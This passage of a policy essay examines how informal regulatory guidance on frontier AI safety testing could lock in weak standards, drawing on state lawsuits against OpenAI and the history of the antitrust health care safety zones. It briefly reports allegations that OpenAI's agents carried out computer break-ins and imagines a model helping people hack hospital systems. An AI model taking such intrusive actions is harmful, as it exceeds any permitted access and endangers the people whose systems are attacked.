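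*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September Florida asked a state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT. The state's lawyers used the company's own calls for regulation against it, writing that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." They also cited break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

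Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they consider the harm foreseeable and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about whether it tests ChatGPT adequately. Some also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

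None of OpenAI's publicly known defences rests on a regulator's guidance. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports that the company responded to the October suits by pointing to its protections for teenagers and saying that no system is perfect. Its legal arguments are clearer in private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its arguments that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable for criminal use of factual information. OpenAI also raises a free-speech defence, which the widow of one victim is contesting.

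OpenAI may have no suitable guidance to cite. If a regulator had informally approved ChatGPT's safeguards, the approval's value in the Florida case would depend on the claim.

| Florida's claim | What the approval could do for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive practices | Judges must give "great weight" to the FTC's interpretations of similar federal law, but other regulators' views have no such status |
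| Negligence | It is evidence of reasonable care |
| Gross negligence | It makes conscious disregard of a danger harder to prove |
| Defective design | It helps show that the design was reasonable, but creates no presumption |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | It may show that OpenAI believed its own statements about safety |
| Public nuisance | Probably little, because the state wants to stop a continuing harm |

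Florida presumes that a product is not defective if it met a relevant government safety standard, but only if the company had to meet that standard to sell the product. The federal government says that its testing is voluntary and that it does not license models, so passing its tests would not trigger the presumption. To use the presumption, OpenAI would also have to accept that ChatGPT is a product, which it denies in the private suits.

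OpenAI could cite the government's "green light" for GPT-5.6. That would not help much with Florida's main allegations, which concern GPT-4o, released two years earlier. It might be more relevant to the claims about hacking agents, since federal officials were interested in what the newer models could do to computer systems. But the states would reply that no federal official had the power to settle their claims.

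## Whether early guidance fixes weak safety expectations

A federal official's approval would give OpenAI little help in a Florida court, but other companies might treat it as a sign of how much testing is enough. If the official was wrong, the mistake could spread through the industry and lead to lock-in, in which an early position becomes hard to change and so outlasts the reasons for it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on existential risk from AI, attributes technological lock-in more to sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others than to the merits of a choice. Quite small or accidental events can start the process, according to the paper, and an official's hasty email could be one such event.

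Applied to informal guidance, the argument has five steps:

1. Regulators give their first guidance when they understand the risks least.
2. Companies build their plans around it.
3. Regulators value consistency, and have to consider those plans before changing their minds.
4. Competitors and courts copy the early position.
5. A low first standard therefore survives after people have learned that it is too low.

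### How well each step holds

Early AI rules often reflect how little regulators knew when they wrote them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that current rules assume developers will keep improving models through ever larger initial training runs, and may fit badly if progress comes from elsewhere. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines have this weakness because they judge a modification by how much computing power it uses. A company can make a model far more dangerous by connecting it to new tools, which takes almost no training.

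But ignorance does not always make regulators lenient. An unsure official may refuse, as the Irish data protection authority did when companies wanted to train on private messages. Regulators can also learn from giving guidance. Upstart, for example, had to send the CFPB test results that the Bureau would not otherwise have had. Ignorance alone is therefore not enough reason to expect the first standard to be low. The most likely reason is that officials depend on the developer for information about a new model, and the developer wants to release it.

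Companies do invest in reliance on guidance, as the car dealers in *Encino* and the investment advisers who relied on SEC letters did. Frontier developers have less to lose if guidance changes, because their largest investments are in chips, data centres and staff, which stay useful if a regulator demands better tests. A stricter test would mostly delay a release. Developers would resist the delay, but they would have done so without any earlier guidance. They would lose a substantial investment only if the new test kept a finished model off the market.

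Officials' wish to be consistent is better documented, chiefly in Ray's and Parrillo's interviews. Recommendation 2024-2, which ACUS adopted in June 2024 on the basis of Ray's study, would strengthen that wish. ACUS advises agencies to store their past answers where staff can find them and to consider them when a similar question arrives. This is fair to the second applicant, but it also makes an early mistake more likely to recur in later answers. The legal pressure to stay consistent is weaker than the argument implies, because American courts let an agency change position if it properly explains the change.

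Copying is common too, though often hard to prove. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compares AI companies' 2023 promises to the White House with a Canadian voluntary code from the same year and the commitments that 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The resemblance might mean that governments copied the White House list or that they consulted the same experts.

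Developers can also choose from many programmes and standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites one survey that found more than 600 "soft law" programmes for AI (unenforceable principles, codes and other schemes) and another that found more than 1,400 technical standards. It mentions lock-in as a danger because these schemes compete for market share. With so many available, no single weak standard is likely to dominate everywhere, but a developer can pick the least demanding one. Courts are the least likely to copy existing standards, at least in American negligence cases after *The T.J. Hooper*, though the Cologne ruling on Meta is evidence to the contrary.

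### The antitrust safety zones

In the early 1990s, American hospitals complained that they could not tell which surveys, mergers and joint projects were legal. One speaker at the U.S. Department of Justice summed up their questions as "What can we do, what can't we do?" A survey of what hospitals charge and what they pay nurses, for example, can help a hospital offer competitive wages, but competitors can also use it to keep prices up or pay down.

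The government responded on 15 September 1993, when Hillary Clinton, then First Lady, joined the Attorney General and the head of the FTC to announce six policy statements as part of the administration's attempt to reform health care. In the Justice Department's *Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements Issued for Health Care Industry* (1993), Anne Bingaman, the head of its Antitrust Division, blamed legal uncertainty for delaying projects that would have cut costs. The Justice Department and the FTC also promised to answer most individual requests for advice within 90 days.

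Each statement contained an "antitrust safety zone", a description of conduct that the agencies would not challenge "absent extraordinary circumstances". The Justice Department and FTC's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* on price and cost information, in a later version that covered all health care providers, allowed written surveys of prices and wages on these conditions:

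- a third party, such as a trade association or consultant, managed the survey
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25 per cent of it
- nobody could work out from the results what a particular provider charged or paid.

The agencies may not have been lowering a standard. They had challenged only eight of well over 200 hospital mergers in the previous five years, and had never challenged hospitals for buying expensive equipment together. Their guidance on those subjects largely described conduct they already left unchallenged. The conditions for surveys were fairly cautious, and the agencies warned that exchanges of future prices would very probably be anticompetitive.

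The agencies revised the statements because the industry wanted more freedom. FindLaw's *The 1996 Justice Department/FTC Statements on Physician Joint Ventures and Multiprovider Organizations* explains that some doctors and hospitals wanted to form joint ventures without sharing the financial risk, and complained that the 1994 version gave them too little guidance. The 1996 revision recognised other ways of integrating their businesses, as an FTC official explained in a speech. The change may have had good economic reasons, but patients and employers, who would pay if the agencies got it wrong, do not seem to have prompted it.

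Lawyers applied the survey conditions far beyond hospitals. Winston & Strawn's *No More Antitrust Safety Zones Part II* describes them as especially influential in the design of data exchanges across industries, and Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023) also describes wide use. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarised the guidance as making a qualifying exchange "presumptively legal", but the agencies had said only that they would not normally sue over health care surveys. They had not said what the law allows, and their statement gave no protection against private plaintiffs. State enforcers also used the statements, according to The Source on Healthcare's *DOJ Withdraws Decades Old Guidance on Antitrust Enforcement in Health Care*.

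The survey conditions lasted almost 30 years, under presidents of both parties. The simplest reason is probably that they had no expiry date, so somebody in government had to decide to spend time removing them. The companies that used them had no reason to ask for their removal. Few cases also arose that might have exposed their faults. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), an information exchange case that the government later prepared to try would have been the first federal enforcement trial of its kind in decades. The safety zones may have helped keep such cases rare.

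In February 2023, Mekki announced that the Justice Department would withdraw the health care statements, in a speech to competition specialists in Miami (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division Delivers*, 2023). She said officials had written the safety zones when companies shared information in manila envelopes and by fax. Software could now extract useful predictions from data more than three months old. A third party could make coordination easier, because an intermediary that collects everyone's data can do more with it than any one competitor. Having five participants also guaranteed little, since at least 15 poultry processors had allegedly exchanged wage data in a case where the Division reached a settlement in 2022.

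Mekki also complained that people had applied the safety zones to industries the agencies had never considered, and this wide use was one of the reasons for ending them.

Technology only partly explains the withdrawal of the safety zones. Mekki's own examples include a 1921 Supreme Court case about information exchange among 365 lumber companies and a 1969 case about 18 cardboard box makers. Those companies shared more detailed information than the safety zone would have allowed, but the cases gave officials in 1993 little reason to think large groups were harmless. A change of leadership also mattered. Jonathan Kanter, who then ran the Division, called the withdrawal "long overdue", and the Justice Department described the statements as "overly permissive" on information sharing. Mekki did not name an exchange that had met every condition and still done harm, so it is hard to say how much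 damage the safety zones allowed.

The Division had no immediate plans to replace the health care antitrust policy statements it had withdrawn and preferred to proceed case by case. The FTC withdrew the same statements that July. American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* objected that recent enforcement actions gave companies too little guidance. In late 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they began asking the public what new guidelines should cover, including data sharing and pricing by algorithm.

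In late 2023 the Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats, which collected detailed data from meat processors, sometimes weekly, and sold them reports comparing their prices, output and costs. Its clients made more than 90 per cent of American broiler chicken sales. Under a settlement the parties proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats would stop selling its reports on meat prices. It could still report costs and output if the data were at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days for decisions about how much to produce. It would also have to offer its reports to meat buyers on similar terms.

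So the government ended up stricter about prices but looser about the age of cost data, accepting half the old three-month wait. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* objected that processors could keep sending the company private information. The settlement is a compromise that binds only Agri Stats, so it does not set a new general standard. Three years after the old guidance was removed, there was no general standard, which suggests that removing guidance may not lead to a better one.

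The safety zones are good evidence that informal guidance can spread and last. They are weaker evidence that a standard set too low at the start did so, because the conditions were reasonable for hospitals in 1993 and became too generous as technology changed and other industries adopted them. AI guidance may be more likely to become outdated in this way than to start out too weak, since a sensible answer about one model can become a bad one within months.

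### Replies to the argument

Officials can easily revoke guidance. The Division ended the safety zones with a speech and a press release, and *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, says agencies can alter guidance "at the drop of a hat". But the Division had had that power for 30 years, and the note concedes that agencies rarely rescind no-action letters. Court review of the kind *Clarke* allowed, which the note opposes, could slow withdrawal further. A developer that held a no-action letter would welcome a ruling like *Clarke*, but the public might not if the letter had set safety expectations too low.

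Another reply is that regulators can tighten guidance, as the CFPB did with its policy on no-action letters in 2025. The history of the safety zones suggests that regulators will not do so unprompted, because requests for revision tend to come from companies that find the guidance too strict, and the people whom regulation protects are unlikely to complain about guidance they have never seen.

A disclaimer can defeat a claim in court but does much less to prevent imitation, because a company can copy its competitor's tests without having a legal right to rely on them. Regulators often say that a disclaimer prevents reliance, but William Funk, a law professor quoted in the Michigan note, thinks that an agency in practice "winks", letting companies understand that they will be safe if they do as it suggests. When the Justice Department withdrew the health care statements, it pointed out that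 guidance is not binding and creates no rights, but lawyers in other industries had still designed exchanges around the statements.

A more serious difficulty for the argument is that developers still have to decide how much testing to do when regulators say nothing, and their choices can become custom. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes voluntary commitments for letting laboratories define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. Waiting for better information can also leave companies with weaker obligations than even a mediocre standard would impose. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), late technical standards were a key reason why the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Companies therefore spent longer with no enforceable duty.

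A regulator worried about lock-in therefore does better to be careful about how it answers, and especially about how long the answer lasts, than to refuse to answer.

### The record of frontier developers

Most of this evidence comes from hospitals, lenders, car dealers and investment advisers. Evidence about frontier developers is scarcer and mixed. No regulator is publicly known to have approved a frontier model's safety tests and later found that it could not demand better ones.

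Some evidence suggests that an early form of safety promise has lasted. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts his argument that companies could try these out voluntarily to provide a prototype for regulation. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. California's SB 53 has since made the practice partly enforceable, as Karnofsky hoped. But developers still write most of the content, so the state has fixed the form of the policies without deciding how safe a model must be.

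The content has been much less stable. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that it did not want to stop alone while others carried on. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes a general pattern in which one laboratory weakens its standards and the others then have a commercial reason to follow. This is close to the opposite of lock-in, because the early standard was relatively high and nothing prevented Anthropic from lowering it.

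A regulator's endorsement might even have helped in that case, since a company would find it more awkward to drop a promise that officials had publicly adopted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early governance can reinforce itself in ways that improve safety. For example, registries of computing power make monitoring easier, and safety standards attract talent and investment. This is plausible, but both it and the pessimistic view are still predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists work from both sides, including Karnofsky's paper and one whose title warns of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" of weakened risk thresholds.

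Governments have changed course quickly. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stated that no institution could compel a frontier laboratory to withdraw a model. Two months later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. In Europe, the AI Office's promise of leniency ended on schedule, and formal requests for information soon followed.

These episodes suggest that sudden reversals pose a greater risk to developers than guidance officials cannot change poses to the public. But governments have dealt with frontier models for only a few years, and nobody could have known three years into the safety zones that they would last for 30. The minimum standards due under the White House Accord in January 2027 will be a better test, because six large companies will then build their internal controls around them.

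### Four versions of the email

The official's view that the developer's tests "look sufficient" could weaken later standards. The risk depends on who sees that view and when it stops applying.

| Version | Who might copy it | Effect of retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| A private email | The same official, when the next developer asks | None that anyone would notice |
| A published letter | Competitors, their lawyers and perhaps a court | Readers may go on citing it for newer models |
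| An assurance for one version of the model | Competitors may copy the tests, but not the assurance | The assurance ends |
| An assurance for one year | Anyone who sees it, though they know it will end | None until the year is over |

The private email is the least likely to set an industry standard, but it is also the hardest to correct, because no outside expert can point out that the official forgot to ask about, say, the model's ability to write malicious code. If the official gives the same answer to the next three developers, the official will have created a policy that no one else knows about.

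Critics could attack a published letter within days, but competitors could also run only the tests it describes. If the letter did not explain what the model could do and why those tests suited it, lawyers might apply it to very different models, as they applied a rule about hospital surveys to other industries.

Tying the assurance to one version of the model would have made the most difference to the developer. The assurance would have ended when the developer first retrained the model, and the developer would have had to go back to the regulator or carry on without one. With a one-year limit, the assurance might have covered the retrained model until the year ran out, though nobody had meant it to. But the accident happened two years after the email, so by then the developer would either have had no assurance to cite or have had to explain its new tools to renew it.

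### Designing guidance that can change

ACUS's Recommendation 2024-2 is the most complete official advice on individual guidance in the United States. It covers written answers, including emails, but not oral ones. An agency that followed it would state in each answer how far the developer could rely on that answer. The agency would base this partly on how complete the developer's information was, how settled the facts and law were, whether either had since changed, and how senior the officials were.

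The ACUS recommendation asks agencies to keep the guidance on their websites current and to mark a document clearly when they change or rescind it, but it does not include expiry dates. These steps help readers, but they rely on an official noticing that something is out of date. Guidance with an expiry date ends unless the agency renews it. Had the antitrust agencies issued their safety zones for five years at a time, they would have had to reconsider them five times before 2023. Expiry dates would give companies with long plans less certainty, a problem familiar from the CFPB's reversals. A busy regulator might also renew everything without reviewing it.

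Letting an assurance lapse when the model changes addresses the problem of AI more directly, and the CFPB included such a condition in its 2025 policy. But a developer that finds a dangerous flaw might hesitate to fix it if the fix would end its protection. A regulator could exempt changes that only add safeguards, if the developer reports them, but the two sides would sometimes disagree about which changes qualify. For example, a new filter may block one kind of misuse but cause the model to fail in some other way.

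*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies rather than models because frontier AI advances so quickly. A regulator could likewise give its view of a developer's testing process instead of a particular model. That guidance would survive retraining, so the developer would not have to request new guidance every few weeks. But an assurance about a process also covers models that nobody has built yet, so a mistake in it would do more harm and last longer.

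Senior approval should reduce careless answers, but it could make lock-in worse. Under the CFPB's 2025 policy, the Director had to sign each letter. ACUS does not require that, but it treats officials' rank as relevant to whether people may rely on them, and it asks agencies to tell applicants whether someone higher up can review an answer. Senior officials have little time, so replies would take longer. A director may also be more reluctant than a junior official to admit a mistake. A senior signature makes guidance more trustworthy to a court, but it also makes the regulator look worse when it changes its mind.

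Publishing guidance has a similar drawback, because it lets competitors copy it. Publication is still usually better than secrecy, because it lets outsiders find mistakes and gives smaller companies the same information as large ones. Ray reports in The Regulatory Review that some agencies refuse to advise individual companies because they think it unfair to those that do not ask. ACUS recommends that agencies publish any answer that affects or may interest other people, unless there are substantial reasons against it, and remove sensitive information first. For a frontier model, that could mean removing a lot. A full account of how a model failed a hacking test might help hackers, but if the letter leaves it out, readers might not be able to judge whether the official was right.

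Inviting outside comment before replying could let a regulator hear from people who know about a danger. ACUS recommends considering it where others probably have relevant information or the answer would significantly affect them, and a frontier model usually meets both conditions. But comment takes time. The CFPB's planned comment period was twice as long as the time President Trump's June order gives the government to examine a model. Competitors could also use the process to delay a launch. A regulator might do better to show the request to a few independent experts bound by confidentiality and invite public comments after it has answered, when it can still revise a time-limited assurance. That would be quicker, but the regulator would choose who reviews the request before it answers.

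Prospective-only enforcement is probably the most useful of these designs against lock-in. Under it, a regulator that changes its mind applies the stricter view only from then on. ACUS suggests it as an alternative to reducing or waiving penalties. It removes the main unfairness of a change, so officials have less reason to delay the change and developers less reason to fight it.

Protecting developers who rely on guidance puts other people at risk. A developer that obtains a lenient answer can sell its model widely before the regulator realizes its mistake, and will face no penalty for the harm done in the meantime. The protection should therefore depend on full disclosure and cover only penalties, so that the regulator can still stop a dangerous model at once. The CFPB's policy gave companies up to six months to wind down a product after losing a no-action letter, unless the product was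 injuring consumers and would continue to do so. Six months would be far too long for a model that was helping people break into hospital computer systems.

A regulator can also avoid naming particular tests. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that open-ended standards, which leave officials room to respond to new information, may on balance be better than more prescriptive ones. An official could have told the developer that its testing must keep pace with what the model can do. That advice would still have applied after the retraining, but it would have given the developer very little of the certainty it had asked for. Developers will soon stop consulting a regulator that answers every question this way.

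ACUS recommends that agencies periodically review their individual answers for subjects that deserve a general rule. Developers, critics and injured people could then argue about the same text before it took effect, and no company would gain an advantage by asking first. But rules are much harder to change than letters or emails, so an agency that turned its early answers about AI into rules too soon would make those answers harder to revise.
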